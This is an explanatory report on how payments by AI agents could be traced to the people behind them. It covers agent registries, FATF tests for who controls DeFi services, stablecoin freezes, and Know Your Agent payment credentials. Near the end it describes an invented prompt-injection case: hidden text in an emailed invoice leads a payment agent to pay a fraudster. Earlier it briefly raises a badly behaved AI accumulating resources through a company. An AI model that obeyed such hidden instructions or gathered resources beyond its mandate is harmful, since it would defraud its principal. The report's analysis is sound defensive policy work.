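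This is a prediction from economic theory, and nobody has tested it with real A-corps. But tracing a payment requires only thin identification, so the police could still use the registry to find an owner even if the managing agents turned out to be poor judges of one another.

A bigger weakness is that A-corps would have limited liability. An owner would normally risk only what he put into the company, $10 in this example. If a sub-agent paid a sanctioned wallet, the penalty could be many times that. By contrast, the two men who ran an unlicensed transfer business from a Brooklyn ice cream shop each had to forfeit $22.4 million. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when they underfund a company, mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud, and that an owner who directs wrongdoing is liable anyway. They would accept wider liability if it proved necessary.

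Other scholars object to letting software run companies at all. Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban because such companies would mostly be useful for crime and could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country could require registration from anyone who wanted access to its markets or computing power. They also consider the danger that a badly behaved AI system could use an A-corp to build up resources. They argue that it would seek resources anyway, and that authorities could at least see and confiscate what an A-corp held.

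### A duty to register and a duty to check

Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. Some businesses would demand it before dealing with an agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with one. A dishonest agent could also present false credentials. Some sellers want anonymous customers, and others would rather not ask who their customers are.

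They therefore propose two duties. AI agents that take economically significant actions would have to act through a registered A-corp and present its credentials. Businesses and platforms that deal with AI agents would have to check those credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. People who shop for themselves would have no new duties. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care.

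The A-corp proposal's duty to check goes further than most countries' hawala rules. Most countries let money transfer businesses deal with unregistered partners abroad, so an unregistered operator could still find people to work with. Under the proposal, an unregistered agent would struggle to buy anything from a law-abiding seller.

The paper estimates that a check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds, because it would use the same methods a browser uses to verify a website. If the data seller checked all 1,000 one-cent payments one after another, the checks would add about two to five minutes in total.

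The seller would not ordinarily need to learn who the principal was. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a credit card. A shop can see that a card is valid, but only the issuing bank can connect it to a customer, and the bank discloses the name when the law compels it. This would protect a company that didn't want its suppliers to know what its agents were buying. Such privacy is hard to reconcile with another part of the proposal, under which changes in an A-corp's ownership go on public record, as with land. If anyone could look up the owner from the A-corp's number, the seller could too. The registry would have to restrict access to owners' names to give them the same privacy as credit card customers.

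### Registering the agent as an object

Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI agent as a legal object, more like a vehicle than a company. Each entry would link the agent to an identified person or company and to digital contracts that set out what the agent may do. A separate software component would check each significant action against those contracts and could refuse it or refer it to a human.

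The public could search this registry by agent but not by the name of whoever is responsible for it. An entry would confirm that somebody is responsible for the agent without revealing who. The registrar would hold the name, and a business that dealt with the agent would learn it from the credentials the agent presented.

Each copy or sub-agent would get a "child entry" under the agent that created it. The travel company's 50 sub-agents would need 50 such entries, and software would create each entry when its sub-agent started. No sub-agent could have wider powers than its creator, and if the company revoked the assistant's authority, the sub-agents would lose theirs too. The entries would remain after the sub-agents stopped running, so investigators could still see which sub-agent had made a payment.

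Blycha and colleagues' design resembles the option in Recommendation 14 of registering every payout agent, while the A-corp resembles the option of making one business responsible for them all:

| | Hawala register | A-corp | Blycha and colleagues' registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry covers | An operator and his business | A company that AI agents run | A single AI agent |
| Who answers for a payment | The operator | The A-corp, and in some cases its owner | The person or company tied to the entry |
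| Helpers | Payout agents register or go on a list | Sub-agents receive permissions from the A-corp | Each sub-agent gets a child entry |

The A-corp would need far fewer entries than a system of child entries, but child entries would give investigators more detail without relying on the company's own files. Neither system exists at scale. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to measure how much harm their design would prevent, but have not yet published the results. They acknowledge that the design mostly affects registered agents and the businesses that deal with them.

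Blycha and colleagues describe several other proposals. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes three levels of registration, the highest of which would require a surety bond, a guarantee that pays out if the agent causes harm. A bond would partly solve the problem of the A-corp with only $10. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of certain high-risk AI systems and their providers, but Blycha and colleagues think most AI agents probably fall outside it. In November 2026, Singapore was considering whether it needed a national registry of agents, according to a newspaper report they cite.

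### Shell companies and their owners

None of these registries would identify a human if the responsible "person" were a shell company, which has little business of its own and exists mainly to hold assets or sign papers. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that many US states let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners. Wyoming asks for the company's name and the details of a registered agent, who accepts official papers for the company. The police might therefore trace an AI agent's entry to a Wyoming company, and find in the company's file only the address of an office that forwards its post.

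The usual reply is that governments can require companies to report their beneficial owners. The United States tried this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), Congress wanted to combat crime carried out through anonymous shell companies. Reporting began in January 2024 and applied to tens of millions of companies and other entities. If it had continued, the police could have asked FinCEN who owned the Wyoming company.

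That reply no longer works for American companies, because FinCEN suspended their duty to report in March 2025 and ended it permanently with a rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. It also announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the duty "a burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners" and said ending it would not compromise national security (Bramwell, *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, 2026).

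According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining duty covers only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States, and these companies report only owners who are not US persons. American companies are exempt regardless of who owns them. A foreigner who wanted to run payment agents anonymously could therefore form a company in Wyoming and not have to report himself to FinCEN, whereas he might have to if he registered a company formed in his own country to do business in the United States.

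A bank or exchange that serves the Wyoming company may still know its owner, because FATF's customer checks extend to beneficial owners. But the company's agents could pay from an unhosted wallet, without using a bank or exchange. A US registry of AI agents would therefore have to collect owners' names itself, as Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps. It would also have to verify them, since an owner who wanted to stay hidden could pay someone else to be listed instead.

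## What if nobody can find the operator?

When nobody can find the person or company that runs an AI agent, there is no one to register. The authorities can still act through businesses the agent depends on, such as exchanges that turn its tokens into ordinary money and issuers that can freeze those tokens. Police can also sometimes trace its payments to a person. Governments already face this problem with financial services that run as programs on a blockchain, and they have registered almost none of these services.

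A hawala operator can't hide from everybody, because he depends on customers and partners who know him. Even the operator in Delhi who delivered cash in a scooter helmet had a phone number that somebody in the network passed on. If police catch one customer or partner, they can question that person about the others.

An AI agent that pays from an unhosted wallet can operate without such relationships. Even after a thousand sales to it, a data seller might be able to give the police only a wallet address and the IP address of a rented server.

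### Hidden, absent and known operators

The routing agent that passes on payments for 500 other agents and earns $100 a day in fees may have an operator who is hiding. She might rent a server under a false name, repair the software when it breaks and move the fees to her own wallet. Legally, she would be running a money transfer business like any other, and the authorities' only difficulty would be finding her.

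She may instead have abandoned the agent. Suppose it earns $100 a day in fees and spends $10 of that on its own computing. She loses interest, and it goes on relaying payments while the remaining $90 a day builds up in its wallet. She could still stop it if she kept the password to the server, but if she lost the password or died, perhaps only the company that owns the server could. An outsider could not tell the abandoned agent from one with a hidden operator until somebody withdrew the fees.

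If the travel company's assistant started relaying payments without being told to, the police could still identify the travel company and the software firm through their accounts and contracts, so a register would add little.

### How FATF looks for control

Decentralised finance (DeFi) has given regulators the most practice with services that seem to have no operator. On a typical decentralised exchange, users deposit two kinds of token in a shared pool. Anyone with a wallet can then swap one kind for the other at a price set by a formula, and the depositors share the fees. No employee approves the trade, and usually nobody asks for a name. DeFi programs held about $87 billion in May 2026, up from $47 billion three years earlier, according to FATF.

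Because FATF's standards bind persons, not software, supervisors have to ask whether any person has "control or sufficient influence" over the service. In its July 2026 report on DeFi, FATF describes control as the ability to make key decisions. A controller might be able to change or pause the program, set its fees, spend its funds or decide who may use it. Someone who draws a significant economic benefit from the service may also count, but an ordinary investor whose tokens merely rise in value does not.

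Seven of FATF's 12 signs of control are visible on the blockchain, such as the power to upgrade the program or a wallet that receives the fees. The other five require outside information, such as who runs the website, employs the developers or speaks for the project. Supervisors have to weigh these signs together. For example, a switch that stops the program during a hack often amounts to control if it is secret, but may not if it is publicly disclosed.

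Many DeFi services have a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which holders of special tokens vote on changes. This voting can hide who is in charge. FATF warns that fewer than 1 percent of wallets may hold a majority of the votes, and that one person can spread tokens across many seemingly unrelated wallets.

The US company bZeroX handed its trading software to Ooki DAO, and bZeroX's founders advertised the move as a way to avoid financial regulation. They kept much of their influence through voting tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, sued the DAO, and in June 2023 a federal judge held that the DAO was a legal "person" and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so the ruling carries little weight as a precedent. The regulator also already knew about the founders' company, so the case doesn't show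 that the test can identify an unknown operator.

### Three categories and a fallback

FATF sorts DeFi services into three categories according to who controls them:

| Category | Who has control | Do FATF's standards apply? | What the authorities should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Someone they can identify | Yes | License or register the controller |
| Centralised, but controllers not readily identifiable | Someone behind a pseudonym or other disguise | Yes | Keep looking, and use the measures for truly decentralised services if they can't apply the rules |
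| Truly decentralised | Nobody | No | Reduce the risk through regulated businesses that deal with the service |

A service with hidden controllers therefore remains formally subject to the standards. FATF expects supervisors to try all reasonable ways to identify the controllers before they give up on applying the standards. They can ask the police, foreign regulators, blockchain analysis companies and the service itself. They can also watch who votes, who signs changes and where the fees go. If all this fails, they should treat the service as unregulated for practical purposes.

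They would then turn to the banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers that deal with it. They might warn these businesses about the risks, or require them to check the customers who use the service. FATF (2026) added in its announcement of the report that banks and exchanges should avoid a DeFi service if they cannot deal with it and still comply with the standards.

The fallback is realistic, because a supervisor cannot inspect a wallet address. But it gives an advantage to people who hide well. A controller who gives her name has to identify customers and report suspicious payments, while supervisors may in practice treat a service whose controller hides her identity like a program that nobody controls. FATF tries to limit this advantage by telling supervisors to keep investigating, to impose penalties where they can and, as a last resort, to ban services that refuse to cooperate.

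### Applying the test to an AI agent

FATF wrote the test for DeFi, so applying it to AI agents is an inference. Supervisors would first have to ask whether the agent provides a financial service to other people. The routing agent does, but the travel company's assistant only buys things for its principal, so the test would not cover it even if nobody knew who the principal was.

Supervisors would then look for the person with power over the routing agent. Several of FATF's signs have close equivalents:

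| Sign of control over a DeFi service | Possible equivalent for the routing agent |
|---|---|
| Power to upgrade, pause or end the program | Power to change its instructions or model, or to shut it down |
| Power to set fees and limits | Power to change its 1 percent fee |
| Receipt of fees or profits | Access to the wallet where the $100 a day arrives |
| Power to approve users | Control of the list of agents it will serve |
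| Operation of the website or app | Operation of the web address where other agents reach it |
| Control of essential outside infrastructure | Control of its server and its account with a model company |

The agent might set the fee itself, perhaps raising it to 2 percent when demand is high. FATF's test does not provide for decisions made by software, so supervisors would look for a human or company that could overrule the agent. An operator who had not logged in for a year could still be the controller if she had kept the password.

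The companies that supply the agent's server and model are harder to classify. They could shut the agent down, but they sell the same service to thousands of customers and don't choose what this agent does. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) does not count businesses as virtual asset service providers if they only supply supporting products, such as hardware for storing keys. By the same reasoning, a server company would probably not be a controller. A company that ran the routing agent for its owner and took a share of the fees might be.

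If the signs pointed to a hidden person, the routing agent would belong in FATF's middle category, and supervisors could use the fallback once they had run out of leads. The agent would count as truly decentralised only if nobody could change it, stop it or take its fees.

Investigators are less likely to lose track of who runs an AI agent than who runs a DeFi program. Users of a blockchain program pay the network's fee each time they run it, so it can continue for years without an owner. An AI agent needs a computer and a model, which somebody has to provide or pay for. If the operator rents them, investigators can ask the supplier for account details, payment records and login times.

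This lead disappears if the operator owns the hardware. FATF (2026), in its yearly update on crypto regulation, warned that criminals may run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers to avoid the safeguards of commercial AI platforms. FATF was concerned about fraud and hacking, but investigators tracing a payment agent run this way would also have no model company to ask.

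### How many DeFi services have countries registered?

Few countries have put the test into practice. In FATF's 2026 survey, 142 jurisdictions answered the questions on DeFi, and FATF did not independently verify their answers:

| Answer | Jurisdictions out of 142 |
|---|---|
| Had assessed the risks of DeFi | 26 |
| Said their risk measures covered DeFi | 44 |
| Had not identified a qualifying DeFi service on their territory | 132 |
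| Required such services to get a licence or register | 4 |
| Had licensed or registered one | 2 |

The figure of 44 overstates how much was done. Only 26 jurisdictions had assessed the risks, so at least 18 of the 44 had measures in place for risks they had not finished assessing.

FATF attributes the low registration figures largely to the difficulty of finding who controls a service. Services operate across borders, often have no legal form and may call themselves decentralised when they are not. Many countries may also have few services to register. FATF estimates that North America and Europe account for about 60 percent of DeFi activity, and that the 12 largest programs hold more than 60 percent of the money. A small country with no DeFi developers could therefore give the same answer as a large country that had never looked for any.

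The survey therefore shows that few governments have used the test, but not how well it works when they try. Bermuda, for example, has licensed a service called DerivaDex to serve up to 1,000 active users, and DerivaDex pays another company to verify their identities. Bermuda's regulator knows who runs DerivaDex, which applied for its licence. A supervisor looking for the routing agent's operator would have no application to work from.

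### Direct payments between unhosted wallets

Even if every country registered every DeFi controller, one AI agent could still pay another directly between unhosted wallets. FATF places its duties mainly on businesses that act for others, so no business has to identify the two parties or report a suspicious payment between them. People who transfer their own tokens must still obey sanctions.

Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these direct transfers, 58 called it high, five medium and three low, according to FATF. But only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collected and assessed data on the size of this market. FATF once tried to measure it but could not give a firm figure because different companies' data disagreed too much.

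The ratings are thus mostly judgements about how easily criminals could use direct transfers, not how often they do. FATF cites analysis that a significant share of illicit stablecoin payments pass through unhosted wallets, but most payments from such wallets could still be lawful. If agents made a million one-cent purchases and criminals made a thousand large transfers, the criminals would account for about 0.1 percent of the payments and possibly nearly all of the money. Supervisors would need to know both proportions to set rules for agents.

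### Holding software authors responsible

If a service has no obvious operator, the authorities may pursue the software or the people who wrote it. The best-known attempts involve Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain. A mixer pools tokens from many users and lets each withdraw the same amount to a new wallet, which makes it hard for outsiders to connect the deposit with the withdrawal.

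The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it. Several users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The developers had given up their power to change the programs that ran the main pools. Sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the court held that a program nobody could own or change was not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

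Prosecutors had more success against Roman Storm, one of the developers. They charged him with conspiring to launder money, to break sanctions and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, the offence that prosecutors used against the hawala operator Mohammad Younis. They pointed to his role in the website and his profits from the service, while his lawyers argued that he could not control what users did with the pools. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the unlicensed business charge but could not agree on the other two. Prosecutors could seek to retry him on those, and Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

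In November 2025 a US court sentenced Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, the founders of another mixer, Samourai Wallet, to five and four years in prison. According to FATF, their service had handled more than $237 million in illegal transactions, and they had advertised it to criminals on a darknet forum. They forfeited more than $6 million in fees.

In both criminal cases, prosecutors relied on more than the fact that the defendants wrote software. The defendants had also promoted a service, helped people use it or made money from it, and several of FATF's signs of control describe similar conduct. By this reasoning, an operator who takes 1 percent of every payment through the routing agent would face much greater legal risk than a programmer who publishes a payment agent for free and cannot change the copies that strangers run.

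The Tornado Cash ruling would probably help an AI agent's operator less than it helped the users of the pools. The ruling concerned programs that nobody could change, but an operator can usually alter an agent or turn it off. Whoever has the key to the agent's wallet can also move the tokens inside, which look much more like property than those programs did.

### Checks at exchanges

If the authorities cannot find an operator, they can look for where the agent's money enters or leaves the blockchain. If the hidden operator of the routing agent converted her fees to dollars at a licensed exchange, she would have to give her name or use someone else's.

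A case from India shows how much an exchange can learn about its customers. The exchange noticed customers with internet addresses in Southeast Asia who received stablecoins, sold them immediately and withdrew the rupees. Staff eventually reached 21 of them through a messaging app, and India's financial intelligence unit concluded that Indians working in scam centres, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were sending their wages home. FATF reports that the analysis located 241 users in or near scam compounds in Cambodia and also revealed new compounds.

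In a French case, an exchange could identify only the sender of a series of payments. It noticed that a customer kept sending small amounts of stablecoins to the same outside wallet for no apparent reason. Blockchain analysis connected that wallet to sanctioned addresses, and the exchange gave the authorities its customer's identity. It had no customer file for the recipient, whom it suspected of belonging to a terrorist organisation.

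AI agents may make such patterns harder to interpret. The travel company's assistant also makes small, frequent payments to one address when it buys weather data. If an exchange reported every such pattern to the authorities, it would report many innocent customers.

Exchanges also cannot help if the money never reaches them. Criminals already use unlicensed brokers who exchange stablecoins for cash without asking for documents. FATF expects exchanges to become less useful as checkpoints if people can spend tokens without converting them to ordinary money. An AI agent could easily do this. The routing agent earns stablecoins, and if its server company accepts them, the agent can pay its bills for years without using an exchange.

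### Freezing the tokens

A stablecoin issuer can stop an agent's payments without knowing who runs the agent. Most large issuers keep a list of blocked addresses in the program that records who holds their tokens. The program checks every transfer against the list and rejects it if the sender's or recipient's address is blocked. If the issuer of USDC blocked the routing agent's wallet, the USDC in it would stay there, even if the operator still had the key.

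Freezing has a wide reach, since FATF estimates that stablecoins make up 90 percent of the crypto assets in DeFi. But an issuer has to act before the money moves. In April 2026, hackers whom analysts linked to North Korea took about $285 million from the trading service Drift in roughly 12 minutes. Another theft that month took about $292 million from KelpDAO. The authorities and companies involved froze about $75 million of that, and the thieves laundered the rest.

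Freezes can also drive people to tokens that nobody can freeze. After an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing, according to FATF. Issuers can also lose control when somebody locks up their tokens on one blockchain and creates substitutes, called wrapped tokens, on another, because the issuer's list may not cover the substitutes.

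An AI agent adds two difficulties, though both are inferences from how wallets work. First, the agent can create a new wallet in moments and ask customers to pay into it. Second, a routing agent's wallet contains other people's money. If an issuer froze $10,000 belonging to 500 customers, a licensed business running the agent could show which of them were honest and help return their money. If nobody could find the operator, each customer would have to make its own case to the issuer.

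An issuer could instead allow transfers only between wallets it has approved. A Swiss financial institution plans to do this for a stablecoin in Swiss francs. A bank or crypto company would verify the owner of each unhosted wallet before the wallet could hold or receive the tokens. This would solve much of the problem of anonymous operators, at least for that stablecoin, but an agent could no longer create a wallet and start paying immediately. FATF observes that issuers more often use lists of blocked wallets, and that approval lists may drive away users who want privacy.

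### Tracing the payments

Police can try to follow an agent's tokens from wallet to wallet until they reach someone they can identify. Software can also group wallets that seem to have the same owner, for example because they always move money together. These methods can identify even people who have taken care to hide. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, a US appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for operating the mixer Bitcoin Fog and found the forensic evidence connecting him to it reliable enough.

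The blockchain trail is usually only part of an investigation. In the Samourai case, authorities in Iceland obtained critical data from the mixer's server there. Portugal extradited Hill to the United States, and Portuguese police found more evidence at his home. An AI agent's operator may similarly leave traces with a server company, in an email account or on a laptop.

Tracing becomes harder when money passes through mixers or across several blockchains. FATF reports that North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025 and used more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets to launder it. Analysis tools don't yet cover some newer blockchains, and they can't easily separate one user's money from another's when a program pools deposits. Different companies' tools also use different methods, so investigators may have trouble comparing results.

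Such investigations also take time and money. Police in several countries helped with the Samourai case, which involved hundreds of millions of dollars. They are unlikely to do the same for a $10 bundle of weather look-ups, or even for the $10,000 that passes through the routing agent each day, unless they connect it to a serious crime. Faisal Shahzad received only thousands of dollars before his attempted bombing in Times Square. If an AI agent had sent a similar sum from an unhosted wallet, police would have had good reason to trace it afterwards, but by then the agent might have stopped running and its server company might have deleted the logs.

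## Can a payment show whom an AI agent is acting for?

A payment can show whom an AI agent is acting for if somebody checks the principal's identity beforehand and sends the result, or a reference to it, along with the money. The Travel Rule already requires banks and crypto companies to send names with many transfers. Payment companies are building similar checks, called Know Your Agent, for AI agents. These checks can connect an agent to a person or company, but they can't prove that the principal wanted a particular payment.

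### Names that travel with the money

The Travel Rule requires the business that sends a payment to tell the business that receives it who is paying whom. The message normally contains both parties' names and account numbers, plus a further detail about the payer, such as a home address or identity number. For crypto, a wallet address can replace the account number. The rule began with bank transfers, and FATF extended it to crypto in 2019. Both businesses must keep the information, and FATF requires the sending business to pass it on immediately and securely.

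In the Dubai transfer, the partner in Peshawar usually receives only the wife's name and number. If both operators followed the rule, he would also have the worker's name, and police in Pakistan could get it from him without asking anyone in Dubai.

Suppose the travel company's assistant pays a hotel $2,000 in stablecoins from a hosted wallet, and the hotel has a wallet at an exchange. The wallet company sends the exchange the names of the travel company and the hotel. The message doesn't show whether an AI agent placed the order or whether it had permission. If the software firm opened the wallet account, the wallet company may have only that firm's name to send as the payer. If either side uses an unhosted wallet, that side has no wallet company or exchange to send or receive the message.

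Most countries with a crypto industry now have a Travel Rule law. In FATF's surveys, 35 of 90 jurisdictions had one by 2023, and 91 of 109 had one by 2026. The share rose from 73 to 83 percent in the last year, partly because fewer jurisdictions responded. The number with a law rose only from 85 to 91.

Enforcement is less common. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law, 55 had not issued findings or orders about the rule or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action on it. So 36 of the 109 had both a law and some experience of applying it. FATF thinks many of the laws are too new for much enforcement, and that some supervisors may be working with companies informally or have cases in progress. Still, the pattern resembles what FATF found for hawala in 2013, when most countries that allowed the trade had rules but had rarely punished anyone.

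### What Know Your Agent adds

Under the Travel Rule, regulated businesses send names to each other, so the seller may never see them. But sellers have their own reasons to ask who is behind an agent. Fraud filters flag purchases that don't seem human, such as one made at 3 a.m. from a rented server, and an honest AI agent may shop the same way. A payments executive in Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026) called this a paradox because tools that protect shops from automated attacks may now turn away real customers.

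Some agents avoid the filters by acting as if they were the customer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites, warns that websites often can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. If the travel company's assistant logs in with an employee's password, the seller's records show a purchase by the employee, with no sign that software made the choice.

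Know Your Agent schemes try to record the agent and its principal separately. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, listed the basic questions at a conference in September 2026: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (Gordon, *'Know your agent'*, 2026). Gong divides the task into five checks:

- Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it?
- What can the agent technically do?
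- What does it have permission to do?
- What evidence do its actions leave, such as instructions, model version and receipts?
- Who can pause it or put things right after a mistake?

The rules for hawala customers deal mainly with the first question. The third matters more for agents, because an agent may be technically able to do far more than it is permitted to do. For example, the travel company's assistant might be able to send $10,000 from the company's wallet when the company has authorised it to spend only $10 on weather data.

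An agent can also have an established identity while its principal remains unknown. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes ERC-8004, a standard on the Ethereum blockchain that gives each agent a permanent identifier and lets others record its reputation. A data seller could learn from such a record that an agent had always paid on time, but the police would still need to find out who its principal was.

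### One payment with KYAPay

KYAPay, a format from the payments company Skyfire, connects the agent to a principal whose identity somebody has checked. Agarwal and Jones (2026) set out the details in *KYAPay Token*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Their draft is a proposal, not an agreed standard, but Skyfire and others have begun to use such tokens.

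For the travel company's weather data, a payment could work like this:

1. An issuer, a company that sellers trust to check identities, verifies the travel company, the software firm and the assistant. It can do this itself or rely on another company's checks.
2. The assistant asks the issuer for a token to use with one particular data seller. The token is a short digital statement with the issuer's signature. It contains a pseudonym for the travel company, the names of the software firm and the assistant, the seller's web domain and an expiry time. It can also contain a spending limit and a way to pay, by card or in the stablecoin USDC.
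3. The assistant attaches the token to its request for a forecast.
4. The seller checks that it trusts the issuer, that the signature is genuine, that the token has not expired, and that the token is meant for its own website. It also compares the price and currency with its own.
5. The seller sends the forecast and collects the payment.

Once the seller has the issuer's public key, it can do these checks on its own computer without contacting the issuer for every one-cent sale.

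By default, the seller doesn't learn the travel company's name. It sees the same pseudonym whenever the travel company returns through the software firm, so it can recognise a regular customer. Another seller sees a different pseudonym, and the two can't use the pseudonyms to discover they share a customer. If a seller needs a real name, for example to deliver a parcel, it can ask for one, but the principal has to agree.

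Sellers may learn more than this in practice. Skyfire's developer documentation page *KYA Token* lists the principal's email address without marking it as optional. The November 2026 draft bars issuers from including an email address unless the seller needs it and the principal has authorised its disclosure.

If the police later investigated the purchase, the seller could give them the token's number and the issuer's web address. The issuer must keep records that connect each token to the identity checks behind it, including the methods, times and evidence. The police could therefore trace the one-cent forecast purchase to the travel company's documents by asking the seller and the issuer. If the payment had been an ordinary one from an unhosted wallet, they would start with two wallet addresses and no name.

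This depends on how long both businesses keep their records. The draft forbids sellers from storing tokens unless they need them for the sale, an audit, a dispute or a legal duty. It leaves the retention period for the issuer's records to local law. Hawala operators fall under FATF's five-year record-keeping standard because they move money, but an issuer that only checks identities might not.

Whether a payment shows whom an agent is acting for also depends on how thoroughly the token's issuer checked that person's identity. Under the token draft, issuers are expected to perform the kind of customer checks that banks do. But a companion document, *Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026), lets verification begin with a check as light as confirming an email address and become stricter when a seller requires it. A token can list the methods the issuer used, but a seller who ignores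 that list might accept a token that leads the police only to an abandoned email account. Unlicensed hawala operators who ask for just a name and a contact number create a similar problem.

The principal can also be an organisation. If it were a Wyoming shell company, the token could be valid even though the issuer knew nothing about the company's owner, unless the issuer also checked beneficial owners.

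### Cancelling a token

Suppose the travel company dismisses the software firm at noon, but the assistant had received a new token at 11:59. The example tokens in Agarwal and Jones' draft last five minutes, so the assistant could keep buying weather data until 12:04.

The July 2026 version of *Using KYAPay Tokens* doesn't define a way to revoke a token. It recommends short lifetimes and advises sellers to ask the issuer whether a token is still valid before a valuable purchase, if the issuer offers such a service. The check would make sense for a $5,000 hotel booking, but for a one-cent forecast it could cost more than the fraud it prevented.

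Revocation is harder when an agent passes its authority on. South warns that if the assistant gives 50 sub-agents permissions that sellers can check without contacting anyone, there is no clear way to cancel all 50 at once. He suggests limiting how many times each permission works. KYAPay has a similar option. One of its example tokens allows up to 1,600 requests at one cent each, with a total limit of $15, which would be reached after 1,500 requests.

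A thief can also copy a token. Unless the token is tied to a secret key that the agent holds, anyone with a copy can use it with the same seller until it expires. Similarly, the code that the worker in Dubai gives his wife could help a stranger who overheard it collect the money. Tying the token to a key stops a thief who has only a copy, but malware on the agent's computer could use the key too.

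If an agent misbehaves, a seller can choose how much to block. Suppose one of the software firm's 300 clients uses the assistant to attack the data seller's website. The seller can block that client's pseudonym and keep serving the other 299. It can also report the client to the issuer, which can refuse to issue more tokens. The companion document advises the issuer to look for corroboration but doesn't otherwise explain how to tell a true report from a malicious one.

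### Card credentials and signed mandates

The card networks' credentials prove something narrower than a KYAPay token does. Agarwal and Jones describe credentials from two programmes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Each consists of a substitute card number and a single-use code, and the network restricts it to one buyer, one seller and one amount. A valid credential shows the seller that the network will let this agent make this payment. The issuing bank knows whose card it is, but the seller doesn't need to. A KYAPay token can carry one of these credentials.

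Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant authenticate an agent, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). This helps the merchant tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol focuses on recording what the user wanted. In the version South described in October 2025, a family looking for a washing machine would first sign an Intent Mandate, a digital record of their instructions, such as a limit of $600. If the agent found a machine for $540, the family would approve the purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If they had authorised the agent in advance, it could create the Cart Mandate itself, as long as the purchase met their conditions exactly. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes signed Checkout and Payment Mandates, which appear to be the current form, and signed receipts.

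If the agent bought two machines by mistake, the mandates could help settle whether the family had authorised the second. They would be less help to police trying to identify the family, unless somebody had verified the signer's identity.

| Scheme | What a valid credential proves | Who can name the principal |
|---|---|---|
| KYAPay | An issuer has checked the principal and connected it to this agent | The issuer or the company that did its checks |
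| Visa and Mastercard credentials | The network allows this buyer to pay this seller this amount | The bank that issued the card |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The merchant is dealing with an agent it can authenticate | Usually the bank, if the agent pays by card |
| Google's mandates | The user signed these instructions or conditions | Normally whoever verified the user for the signature or the payment account |

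A signed spending limit works only if someone tracks the total spent. Suppose the travel company authorises $10 in total, and 50 sub-agents check the balance at once. Each sees $10 available and spends it, for a total of $500. *Provable Authority* proposes to prevent this by reserving part of the limit before each payment goes ahead. Its design would also check an agent's authority against the same records the company uses to track which employees may spend money. This would help a seller tell whether the company still allows the purchase.

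### The trials of September and November 2026

In September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they would develop common standards for recognising and verifying AI agents. Without such standards, one card network might trust an agent that another network or a digital wallet does not recognise. The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, an industry group that Singapore's central bank convened. According to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026), each network and wallet will keep its own risk controls, so a common standard would not oblige any of them to accept a particular agent.

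That month Ant International also introduced a business account that AI agents can use within set permissions (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, 2026). The customer is the business, not the agent as the headline might suggest, so the provider can identify the business when the account opens.

Two trials were under way by November. In the first, which Visa runs with the payment software companies BILL and Billtrust, AI agents make live payments on invoices that the buyer has approved. Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment.

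The second involved Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan Payments, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could request a currency exchange when the balance needed it. Kinexys' agent checked the identity of Hyundai Card's agent and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. It could then make the trade, refuse it or refer it to a human. The companies have completed the first phase, with one agent on each side, and plan to test several at once.

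Daly gives no results for either trial, such as the number of payments, the amount of fraud or how often the checks wrongly refused an agent. Both trials involved companies that already had business relationships, so they can test whether an agent stays within its authority but offer little evidence about identifying a stranger, which is the harder problem for the police.

### A valid credential for a payment nobody wanted

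*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI (Royal United Services Institute), describes an invented case. A small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details. The agent follows the instructions and pays the fraudster without the owner ever seeing the payment.

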